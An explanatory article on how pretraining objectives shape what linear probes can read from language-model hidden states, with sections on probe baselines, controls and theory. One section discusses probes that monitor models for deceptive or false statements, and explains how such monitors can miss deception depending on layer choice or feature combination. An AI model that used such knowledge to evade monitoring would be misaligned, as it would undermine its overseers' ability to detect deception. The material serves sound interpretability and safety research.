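# How pretraining objectives shape what linear probes can read from neural networks

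## Pretraining objectives, layers and linear probes

Developers first pretrain most large neural networks on a prediction task whose answers come from the raw data, such as predicting the next word of a text, and then tune them for use. The pretraining objective consists of this task and its loss, the number that training reduces. As the trained network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can fit a small classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a property of the input from these numbers alone, such as the tense of the main verb or whether a statement is true.

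A linear probe can give very different results on two networks that process the same text. Differences in size, training data, architecture and pretraining objective can all cause this. The objective determines which parts of the text can influence a given hidden state. It also favours some ways of encoding information over others, and a linear probe can read only some of them.

### Tokens, hidden states and layers

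A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google's text model BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). The network turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then revises. In a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer can be written as two additions to the vector (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*). An attention step adds information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward step adds the result of a calculation on the token's own vector. The hidden state is a token's vector after a given layer. In the smaller BERT, it is 768 numbers long.

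BERT comes in versions with 12 and 24 layers, so layer 12 is the last layer of one and the middle of the other. Relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total, puts both on one scale. There is some evidence for comparing layers this way. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from every layer of a small Qwen 2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) to every layer of a large one (14 billion), and layers at the same relative depth matched best. Both models belong to one family and learned by next-token prediction, so the result supports comparisons across size but leaves open whether relative depth is comparable across pretraining objectives.

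Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that models trained on next-token prediction compress their hidden states sharply around the middle of the network, while models trained to predict hidden words change more mildly from layer to layer. They also tested every layer's output on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by between 2% and 16% on average. They argue that the last layer can become too specialised for the pretraining task. Comparing two objectives only at the last layer may therefore mostly measure that specialisation.

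### Four objectives on one sentence

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, illustrates several pretraining objectives with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The table extends this illustration, and a blank stands for a hidden word.

| Objective | What the network receives | What it must produce |
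|---|---|---|
| Causal language modelling | Thank you for inviting me to your | "party", and likewise every other word from the words before it |
| Masked language modelling | Thank you ___ ___ me to your party ___ week | "for", "inviting", "last" |
| Contrastive learning | The full sentence twice, with a slight random disturbance each time, and a batch of other sentences | Two vectors that lie close together and far from those of the other sentences |
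| Denoising | Thank you ___ ___ me to your party apple week | The whole original sentence |
| Denoising by diffusion | The sentence with a random share of its words hidden, anywhere from none to all | All the hidden words at once |

In causal language modelling, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "party" therefore depends only on the first eight words. Changing "last week" to "next week" leaves that state identical, so no probe can determine from it whether the party is over. The state at "week" can contain the answer, which is one reason researchers often probe causal models at the last token of a passage.

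Masked language modelling lets information flow in both directions, so the state at "party" can differ between the two sentences. Devlin and colleagues explain that ordinary word prediction would be trivial for a network with two-way attention, because each word could indirectly "see itself". BERT therefore selects 15% of the tokens as targets. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and leaves 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask every target because the mask symbol never appears once the model is in use. The input doesn't show which words the network will have to predict, so the network has to keep a usable representation of all of them. Later work often masks more tokens. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) tested rates from 20% to 50% and found no single best rate across tasks and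 model sizes.

According to *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026), idealised causal and masked objectives differ only in the context available for each prediction. In real training, they also differ in the number of predictions. A causal model learns from a prediction at every token, while BERT learns from predictions at about one token in seven.

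Contrastive learning trains a network by comparing vectors and requires no word prediction. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) passes each sentence through the network twice with dropout, which sets a random share of internal values to zero, so the two resulting vectors differ slightly. Training pulls these two vectors together and pushes the vectors of other sentences away. When both passes used the same dropout pattern, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and human ratings on a standard test fell from 82.5 to 43.6 (out of 100). For images, the two inputs are usually random crops or distortions of the same picture.

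Contrastive learning is seldom the first training objective for text models. Gao and colleagues started from a pretrained BERT, and *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian language models, describes contrastive training that updates every parameter of a pretrained causal model. The original and contrastive objectives both shape the hidden states of such a model, which makes it a poor test case for either objective alone.

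Denoising trains a model to reconstruct the original from a damaged copy. The damage can be a blank, a wrong word ("apple" in the table) or, in another variant from the T5 paper, fully shuffled word order. Devlin and colleagues distinguish BERT from denoising because it predicts only the masked words and does not reconstruct the whole input. The difference is small, though, and diffusion language models are close to the boundary.

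Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model called LLaDA with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, they drew a masking rate at random between 0 and 1 and hid each token with that probability. The network has no causal restriction and predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and the loss counts only those tokens. The method is close to BERT's, but LLaDA trains on texts that range from nearly complete to nearly blank. This range lets it generate text by starting with only masks and filling them in over many steps. Other diffusion models replace words with random tokens instead of masks (*LLaDA-o*, 2026).

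### The linear probe and its scores

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and returns a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector w contains one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds a constant, b, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A value of p above 0.5 counts as a yes. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a flat boundary perpendicular to it separates yes from no.

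*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network and saves the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then keeps the network frozen and adjusts the probe's weights w and bias b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. This problem is convex, so any minimum the search finds is the best one. For more than two classes, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights per class. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses linear probes to recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single vector.

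Accuracy is the share of new examples that the probe classifies correctly. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe for truth gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies three of the five correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. It scores the true statement higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false statement, for an AUROC of 0.83. The probe orders the statements better than its accuracy suggests, and lowering the cutoff to 0.3 would raise its accuracy to 80%.

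Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) does this at the final token to distinguish preferred from rejected answers, and reports accuracy, AUROC and other scores. Such scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of the same kind of probe fitted to an untrained network.

### Present or linearly readable

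Linear probes often do better at deeper layers, even though each layer uses only the previous layer's output and so cannot add information about the input. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. The information was there from the start, and the layers rearranged it so that a flat boundary could separate the classes more accurately. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by printing a picture of a lion next to the raw code of its image file. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture.

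Those probes predicted the same classes that ResNet-50 was trained to predict. Its output layer is a linear classifier, so training directly pushed the last hidden state to make those classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio regard any separability in earlier layers as a by-product. Training does not directly push any layer, even the last, to make a property linearly separable if the objective does not target it.

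A hidden state can fully determine a property that a linear probe cannot detect. For example, if the state consists of two numbers, a and b, each either 0 or 1, a linear probe cannot detect whether exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | Exactly one on? | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe cannot compute the XOR of a and b, even though a and b fully determine it. Let s(a, b) be the probe's score before the sigmoid. Because the score is linear, s(0,0) + s(1,1) always equals s(1,0) + s(0,1). A correct probe would need both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. For instance, the score a + b − 0.5 fails only when a and b are both 1.

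That 75% accuracy overstates how well the probe separates the yes cases from the no cases. If the four cases are equally common, every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the scores of the yes cases and the no cases are spread symmetrically around the same midpoint. Cross-entropy training settles on weights of zero and a probability of 0.5 for every case, so it doesn't find the line that reaches 75%.

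If a later layer adds a third number, the product ab, a probe with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a constant of −0.5 gets every case right, because the answer equals a + b − 2ab. The product adds no new information, since a and b determine it, but the network has done the multiplication that the probe could not do. This takes a single unit that computes a + b − 1 and replaces negative results with zero.

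In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small causal model on Othello transcripts solely to predict legal next moves. They then probed its hidden states for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below 20% error, while probes with an extra non-linear layer got as low as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

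Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% for the colour labels. The gap has the same cause as in the two-number example, because an occupied square is black when either the disc belongs to the player to move or white is to move, but not both. The training objective may explain why the model represents the board this way, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both players once discs are described as mine and yours. The model also uses this representation to predict moves. When Nanda and colleagues pushed hidden states along the probe's directions to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors, against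 2.72 without the push.

A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the form in which the network stores a property. This limits what can be concluded from *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (Alajrami and Aletras, 2022), which used non-linear probes to compare models with the same BERT architecture and training data but five different objectives. One nearly absurd objective was to predict the sum of a hidden word's character codes, modulo 5. The resulting model scored 81.4% on a test of sentence structure, compared with 76.9% for ordinary masked language modelling, and most differences across nine such tests were small. These results are a reason not to expect the objective to explain everything, but they are better evidence of what information is present than of what is linearly readable.

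### Why this matters for safety monitoring

Some safety researchers want to monitor language models with probes that detect false or deceptive statements from hidden states, without relying on what the model writes. Such a monitor works only if the property is readable in that model at the layer and token being probed.

Suppose a model's hidden states linearly encode both whether a claim is true and whether the model is affirming it. The model says something false when it affirms a false claim or denies a true one, which means that exactly one of the two features is present. If the network never combines these features, separate linear probes for truth and affirmation could both be perfect while a linear probe for false statements did no better than guessing on a balanced test. The failure of such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't internally represent whether its own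 statements are false.

Choosing a layer is already a practical problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception probes at 20% of a model's depth, the standard position in an earlier benchmark, with probes at 66%. It uses the deeper position because previous work had found that deception is easiest to detect in the middle-to-late layers and much harder to detect in the final third. A probe at the wrong depth could miss deception that a probe a few layers away would detect, and a depth that works for one causal model may not work for a model trained with another objective.

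## What a probe score shows and what it does not

A probe can score well on a property that pretraining did nothing to expose. The wording of the examples may reveal the labels, a probe may score as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, or the probe may learn the task from its own training examples. Each problem has its own control, and without these controls a researcher can credit a pretraining objective with something that came from the data or the probe.

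### Labels that follow from the wording

A text-only floor controls for wording. It is the score of a classifier that receives simple text features, such as counts of words and short letter sequences, but no hidden states. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) computed floors for four published sets of probes on language models. One set tests whether hidden states separate true statements from false ones. On two of its datasets, which compare pairs of numbers, the text-only classifier was 97% to 99% accurate. A statement that ninety-five is larger than some other number is usually true, so a classifier can do well without comparing the numbers. A high probe score on those two datasets therefore gives little information about the network.

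Transfer between datasets is a better test, because wording that predicts the label in one dataset often doesn't in another. After training on the number comparisons, the published probes classified statements about Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, against 49% for the text-only classifier. Another set of probes predicts a chat user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a text-only classifier reached 92% to 98%. The role-played conversations in that dataset openly hint at these attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents them.

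Benchmarks for hallucinations (fluent but false answers) have the same problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that four of six benchmarks put both the correct and the false answer into the model's input. On one of them, HaluEval, scoring answers by their wording alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. A linear probe on the changes between upper layers reached 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

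Garg pairs the floor with a ceiling, the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes a share of it:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, the moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is 100%. The floor is 80%, the score of a classifier that receives a record of who placed each disc but does not compute which discs flipped. The linear probe for black, white and empty squares reaches 74%, so its share of the headroom is (74 − 80) / (100 − 80), or −30%. The linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" recovers 92% of the headroom above a similar floor, so its score reflects the effect of flips.

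When the data change, a probe's score needs to be compared with its ceiling. Garg trained small Transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on noisier data. The probe's R², the share of the target's variation that it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom changed little, from 78% to 82%. The new data contained less information about the target, and the network extracted about the same share of it as before.

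### What an untrained network exposes

A text-only baseline depends on which features the researcher thinks to include. An untrained network of the same architecture is a more general baseline. Even with random weights, the network gives different words different vectors, so a probe trained on the average hidden state of each film review can learn which words are common in positive reviews.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scan study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. For the 2025 paper, researchers trained linear probes for sentiment on every layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on pretrained BERT clearly beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did their scores differ significantly from those on the random copies, although later layers came closer to a significant difference.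 For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, probes on pretrained BERT did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. A researcher who compared BERT only with guessing would have concluded that pretraining made both properties readable at every layer. The sentiment test used just 1,000 sentences, so a larger one might still find a difference.

In a third test, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160M, a small causal model. As a control, they randomised the model's layers but kept its trained input word vectors. Those vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers ended up clearly above that baseline. This control isolates what the trained layers add. But pretraining also produced the input vectors, so measuring the objective's full effect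 would require randomising those too.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

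The first tests used ELMo, a 2018 text model built on recurrent networks. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task could easily come from memorisation. The linear probe also memorised a lot, which is a reason to keep the control even in studies that use only linear probes.

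Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower than its first on parts of speech (96.6% against 97.2%) but had a higher selectivity, at 31.4. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3%, with a selectivity of only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity as a shortcut, and that the second layer makes this harder. Pretraining objectives may also differ in how well they preserve word identity, so one objective could appear to teach more grammar only because its hidden states make words easier to recognise.

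*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on the control comes from the probe alone. Hidden states that make words easy to recognise also make the random labels easy to learn, so selectivity is more useful for choosing a probe than for ranking networks.

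Some recent studies use random labels that aren't tied to recurring words. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) probed the hidden states of the language model DeepSeek-R1 for its final answer to multiple-choice questions. A probe that combines the states of many tokens was 88% accurate, and a linear probe was 32% accurate. A many-token probe trained on random labels was 28% accurate, close to chance. This last result is weak evidence that the successful probe didn't learn the task itself, because random labels can't help any probe with new examples, however much it can memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's version, the same words recur in the test data, so memorising their labels raises the score.

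### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a formal version of "readable by this class of probe". Let V be the set of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The usable information that a hidden state X provides about a label Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V can achieve given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For linear regression, the difference equals R² times the variance of the target.

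The two-number example from the previous section shows how linearly usable information differs from mutual information. When all four combinations of a and b are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether exactly one of the two numbers is 1. No linear probe on a and b can reduce that uncertainty, so the linearly usable information is zero. It rises to one bit once a later layer adds the product ab, while the mutual information is one bit both before and after.

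Computation can create usable information, which Xu and colleagues compare to decrypting an intercepted message. A probe score depends on both the hidden states and the class of probes, so changing the class can change which of two networks scores higher.

Subtracting a baseline score can hide information that a hidden state adds to the baseline. Suppose the state encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Because most words are not ambiguous, a probe on this state would do worse than a probe on plain word vectors, and the state would seem to add nothing. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) is meant to fix this. It trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, and reports the difference between their scores.

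In RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, ordinary baseline subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the word vectors fades, while information from context remains available much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same layer pattern. So if models trained with different objectives produce different curves across layers, they may differ in how many layers retain word identity.

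### Similar scores with different causes

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) combined several of these controls in eight causal language models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and OLMo families. The models processed technical drawings as text that listed each shape and its coordinates. Linear probes then predicted the relation between a pair of shapes, such as parallel, tangent or none. They also predicted the constraint status of the whole drawing, which is whether its rules leave some parts free to move, fix everything exactly, or fix too much. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all classes equally.

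| Predictor | Relation between two shapes | Constraint status |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted decision trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, untrained networks | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear probe, pretrained networks | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Relations and constraint status both score about 0.7 in the pretrained networks, but pretraining adds 0.174 to 0.220 to the score for relations and only 0.041 to 0.051 for constraint status. Random layers already make most of the constraint status linearly readable. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that pretraining had taught the networks both properties about equally well.

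The table also shows that the right floor depends on the question. For a claim about linear readability, the relevant floor is the linear one, which is 0.372 for relations. A linear probe on pretrained hidden states scores far above it, because pretraining has put the relations into a form that the probe can use. Boosted trees, which can combine features non-linearly, do about as well on the raw numbers as the linear probe does on the hidden states, so the networks add almost nothing for relations when boosted trees are the floor.

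The gap between the two gains is probably real, since it appears in all eight models, but its size is less certain. Liang and colleagues chose the layer where the pretrained network did best on relations, and used that layer for both properties and for the untrained network. This choice favours a large pretraining gain for relations. The labels for constraint status come from an approximate count that can be wrong, which may lower the highest score a probe can reach. The gain for constraint status could therefore be small because there was little room for improvement.

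### Readable information and the network's behaviour

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the information a probe can read. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, so the information was available, but the models scored only between 0.028 and 0.344 when asked to name the relation in the same drawings. Fine-tuning three of the models on only 400 examples raised the scores of their own answers to between 0.637 and 0.699.

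A more direct test is activation patching, in which a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision Transformer that they had fine-tuned to count up to ten simple shapes. They compared the effect of patching with linear probes for the count at the same tokens:

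| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Image patch that contains a shape | Probes read the count poorly, but patching changes the answer | Probes exceed 90% accuracy, but patching has no effect |
| Summary token that feeds the classifier | Probes exceed 90% accuracy, but patching has no effect | Patching changes the answer |

Huang and Chang offer a tentative explanation. In the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the shapes to the summary token, so later layers can overwrite a change to that token. By the final layers, the transfer is over, and the states at the shapes no longer affect the answer. The experiment covers one network and one artificial task, but it shows that the layer where a probe does best need not be the layer that matters most for the output. If probe accuracy peaks at different depths in networks trained with different objectives,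 that difference alone doesn't show where each network does the computation.

Steering tests the probe's own direction by adding it to the hidden states during a run. In the Othello model, this changed the predicted moves in the expected way. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried steering on hallucinations in seven causal models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect wrong answers to 500 trivia questions, then pushed the hidden state along the resulting direction just before the answer began. They tried six strengths, and steering didn't correct a single wrong answer in any model.

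The main experiment behind that result changed only one layer at one token position, and only a correct answer counted as a success. Pushing a model towards "true" cannot make it produce a fact it never learned, even if the direction affects how the model answers. The experiment shows that successful detection doesn't guarantee a way to correct the answer, but it doesn't establish whether the direction has any causal role.

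Roy and colleagues also compared the probes with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. Confidence detected wrong answers better than the probes did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters (AUROCs of 0.711 to 0.761, against 0.660 to 0.726 for the probes). However, the probes can run before the model has written anything.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found the opposite order on the HaluBench benchmark. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a linear probe on a single layer reached an AUROC of 0.91, while the average log-probability of the answer's words reached 0.56. A text-only score reached 0.77 on that benchmark, so wording may account for part of the probe's lead. The two studies are a good reason to report both probe scores and confidence, though they don't support a general ranking of the two.

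### A fair comparison of objectives

Other differences between models could easily be mistaken for an effect of the pretraining objective. Roy and colleagues found that the best layer for detecting wrong answers was at 25% of the model's depth in Pythia-6.9B and at 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models learned by next-token prediction and are almost the same size, but they differ in architecture, training data and later tuning, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. If one of the models had been a masked language model, the gap would have looked like evidence about objectives.

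A fair comparison therefore requires networks of the same size and architecture, trained on the same data, that differ only in their objective. Text models can't meet this condition perfectly, because causal models can't attend to later tokens and masked models normally can. It is best to treat this restriction as part of the objective and to give each model's untrained baseline the same attention pattern as the model.

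The token position must be chosen carefully for the same reason. Averaging over all tokens can put a causal model at a disadvantage, because its hidden states at early tokens contain no information from later words. At the last token, both models' hidden states can draw on the full text, but masked pretraining may not train a model to collect information there. Reporting scores for both methods shows whether the models' ranking depends on this choice.

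Each network also needs the same layer search, over the same relative depths, with the layer chosen on data that isn't in the final test. The best of 30 layers will tend to look better than the best of eight by luck alone. The untrained networks need this search too, because otherwise the comparison is between the best layer of a pretrained network and an arbitrary layer of its baseline.

Once these conditions are met, the number to compare is each objective's gain over its own untrained baseline, ideally across several random initialisations. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* computes a p-value as (1 + k)/(1 + n), where k is the number of untrained networks, out of n, that score at least as high as the pretrained one. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.5 with one untrained network and about 0.01 with 100.

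## Theory: why predicting tokens makes some properties linear

Causal and masked language models usually turn their final hidden states into predictions in the same way. The network takes the dot product of a state with each vocabulary token's output vector. The softmax function then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. This output step makes certain properties linear in the final state, whatever the earlier layers compute.

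### Log-odds at the last layer

Let h be the final hidden state and u_t the output vector of token t. The model gives t the probability

p(t) = exp(h·u_t) / Z

where Z is the sum of these exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Z is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. For the tokens "yes" and "no", this leaves

log(p(yes) / p(no)) = h·(u_yes − u_no)

The left side is the log-odds of "yes" against "no", and the right side is a linear function of h.

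Suppose a model reads a film review and the question "Did the reviewer like the film?", then gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. The log-odds are log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. If h is (2, 1) and the output vector for "yes" minus the one for "no" is (0.5, 0.39), their dot product is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.39 = 1.39. A linear probe with weights (0.5, 0.39) and no constant returns sigmoid(1.39) = 0.8, the same probability the model gave "yes". Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, with the rest on other tokens, would give the same log-odds.

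Any property that equals such log-odds, or a weighted sum of them, is therefore linear at the last layer. Whether the next word is a verb generally isn't such a property, because the probability of a group of words is a sum of exponentials. The logarithm of that sum does not reduce to a single product with h unless the probabilities of the words in the group stay in fixed proportion to one another.

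The derivation also applies only at the token where the answer is due, here the end of the question. Researchers more often probe the end of the review, before any question. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) defines linear probing by comparing these two positions. A model passes the test for a question if a linear probe on its state before the question reproduces the answer probabilities that the model would give after it. The model will pass if the question changes the relevant part of the state by a fixed linear map plus a constant. Next-token training does not require this, because the loss at the end of the review only requires a good guess about the next word.

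### A hidden word with context on both sides

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to masked prediction. Here, h is the final state at the masked word's position, and the log-odds compare candidates for that word.

In the sentence "The film was ___, and we left after ten minutes," a causal model's state at "was" depends only on the first three words, so its log-odds of "great" against "dull" may be close to zero. A masked model's state at the blank can also reflect the words "we left after ten minutes." Both models' log-odds are linear in their states, but only the masked model's can contain much information about this viewer's opinion.

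The guarantee for masked models is weaker at visible words, which researchers usually probe. Among visible words, BERT's training loss counts only those that are prediction targets, about 3% of all tokens. At those positions, the visible word is a strong clue to the answer, so the log-odds largely reflect that word's identity. BERT also has a small non-linear layer between its last hidden state and its output vectors, and the derivation applies to that layer's output rather than to the last hidden state.

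The choice of context also affects the output vectors. Wang proves that if prediction is perfect and the vectors are not degenerate, two words have the same output vector exactly when they occur in the same distribution of contexts. For a causal model, the context is only the preceding text, while for a masked model it also includes the following text. The word after "a" or "an" determines which is correct, but the preceding words often don't, so masked prediction favors different output vectors for the two more strongly than causal prediction does.

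In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, Wang found that the distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences in their contexts. The guarantee is weak for rare words, because a model can predict them badly without raising its average loss much. Wang also splits a linear probe's excess error into a part that comes from pretraining and a part due to the limited number of labelled examples, and only the second part shrinks with more labels.

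### What equally good predictors share

Token prediction does not fix the coordinates of the hidden states. For any invertible matrix A, replacing each hidden state h with Ah and each output vector u with (A⁻¹)ᵀu leaves every logit unchanged. Transforming a probe's weights in the same way as the output vectors leaves its scores unchanged too. Distances and angles between hidden states can therefore change a lot without affecting what a linear probe can read.

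A partial converse also holds. Suppose two models have final hidden states of the same size and make identical predictions for every text. If these states and the differences between output vectors both span the whole space, an invertible linear map relates one model's final states to the other's. A property that is linearly readable from one model's final states is then linearly readable from the other's.

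Marconato and colleagues extend this result to models of different sizes and to models whose final state has a component that doesn't affect any prediction. The component that affects predictions is the same across equivalent models up to a linear map, but the unused component can be distorted in any way. A linear property that depends only on the used component therefore holds in all equivalent models or in none, though the theorem doesn't determine which.

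It also doesn't relate models trained with different objectives. A causal and a masked model predict from different contexts, so they cannot be equivalent in the required sense. Even two causal models must share a vocabulary for it to apply, and Llama and Qwen don't. Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but they haven't proved it.

The theory also fails to explain some of the observed regularity. Plots of word vectors along the directions of greatest variation often show parallel differences between related words, even though large distortions of the unused component could hide this pattern. Something else, perhaps the training algorithm or the choice of vector size, seems to keep those distortions small.

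*All or None* assumes perfect optimisation and enough capacity to match the data, but real models never make identical predictions. Training reduces cross-entropy, which is equivalent to reducing the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between the true and predicted probabilities. However, nearly identical predictions do not guarantee that two models' hidden states are linearly related. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with a small KL divergence between them whose hidden states are related non-linearly.

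The discrepancy can come from very unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, their log-probabilities differ by almost 14, but this adds only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that two models with similar logits do have approximately linearly related final states. They also prove a bound that connects the two measures when every token has a probability of at least τ:

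squared logit distance ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Even for a KL divergence of 0.01, the upper bound on the squared logit distance would then be more than 200,000.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained small image models, the students, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities using the KL divergence often lost attributes that were linearly readable in the teacher, while students trained to match its logits preserved them much better. A linear probe can therefore give quite different results on two models with almost the same loss.

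### From words to concepts

Log-odds between tokens explain why a linear probe can separate "yes" from "no", but most probes target something more abstract, such as sentiment or gender. Latent-variable accounts extend the explanation to these properties by assuming that hidden concepts generate the text.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use concepts with two values, such as royal or not royal. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". They assume that every combination of concept values has its own token and that a context affects the prediction only through the concepts it fixes.

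Suppose the log-odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, regardless of the other concepts. Then the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" has the same dot product with each of those contexts' hidden states as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". The two differences are therefore parallel within the space that those hidden states span. The assumption holds if all concepts are independent, but it is too strict for ordinary language.

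Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about training. When a context settles the gender, the wrong word should have a probability of zero. A softmax never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the log-odds of the right word. Many solutions would do this, but gradient descent tends towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin, a tendency known as its implicit bias. In a simplified version of the task with fixed context states, the vector differences for all word pairs converge on that direction. If the context states also change during training, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, the difference between the context states, which are what probes read, converges on it as well.

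The proof covers one concept at a time and an exponential loss, so its setting is far from the training of a full language model. In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The simulated models predicted randomly hidden entries in a list of concepts, which resembles masked prediction more than causal prediction, so the mechanism does not seem to depend on reading from left to right.

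In Llama 2, the difference between the representations of a sentence in French and in Spanish was more similar to the matching difference between output vectors than to unrelated differences. This is consistent with the theory, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations, so other influences may also play a part.

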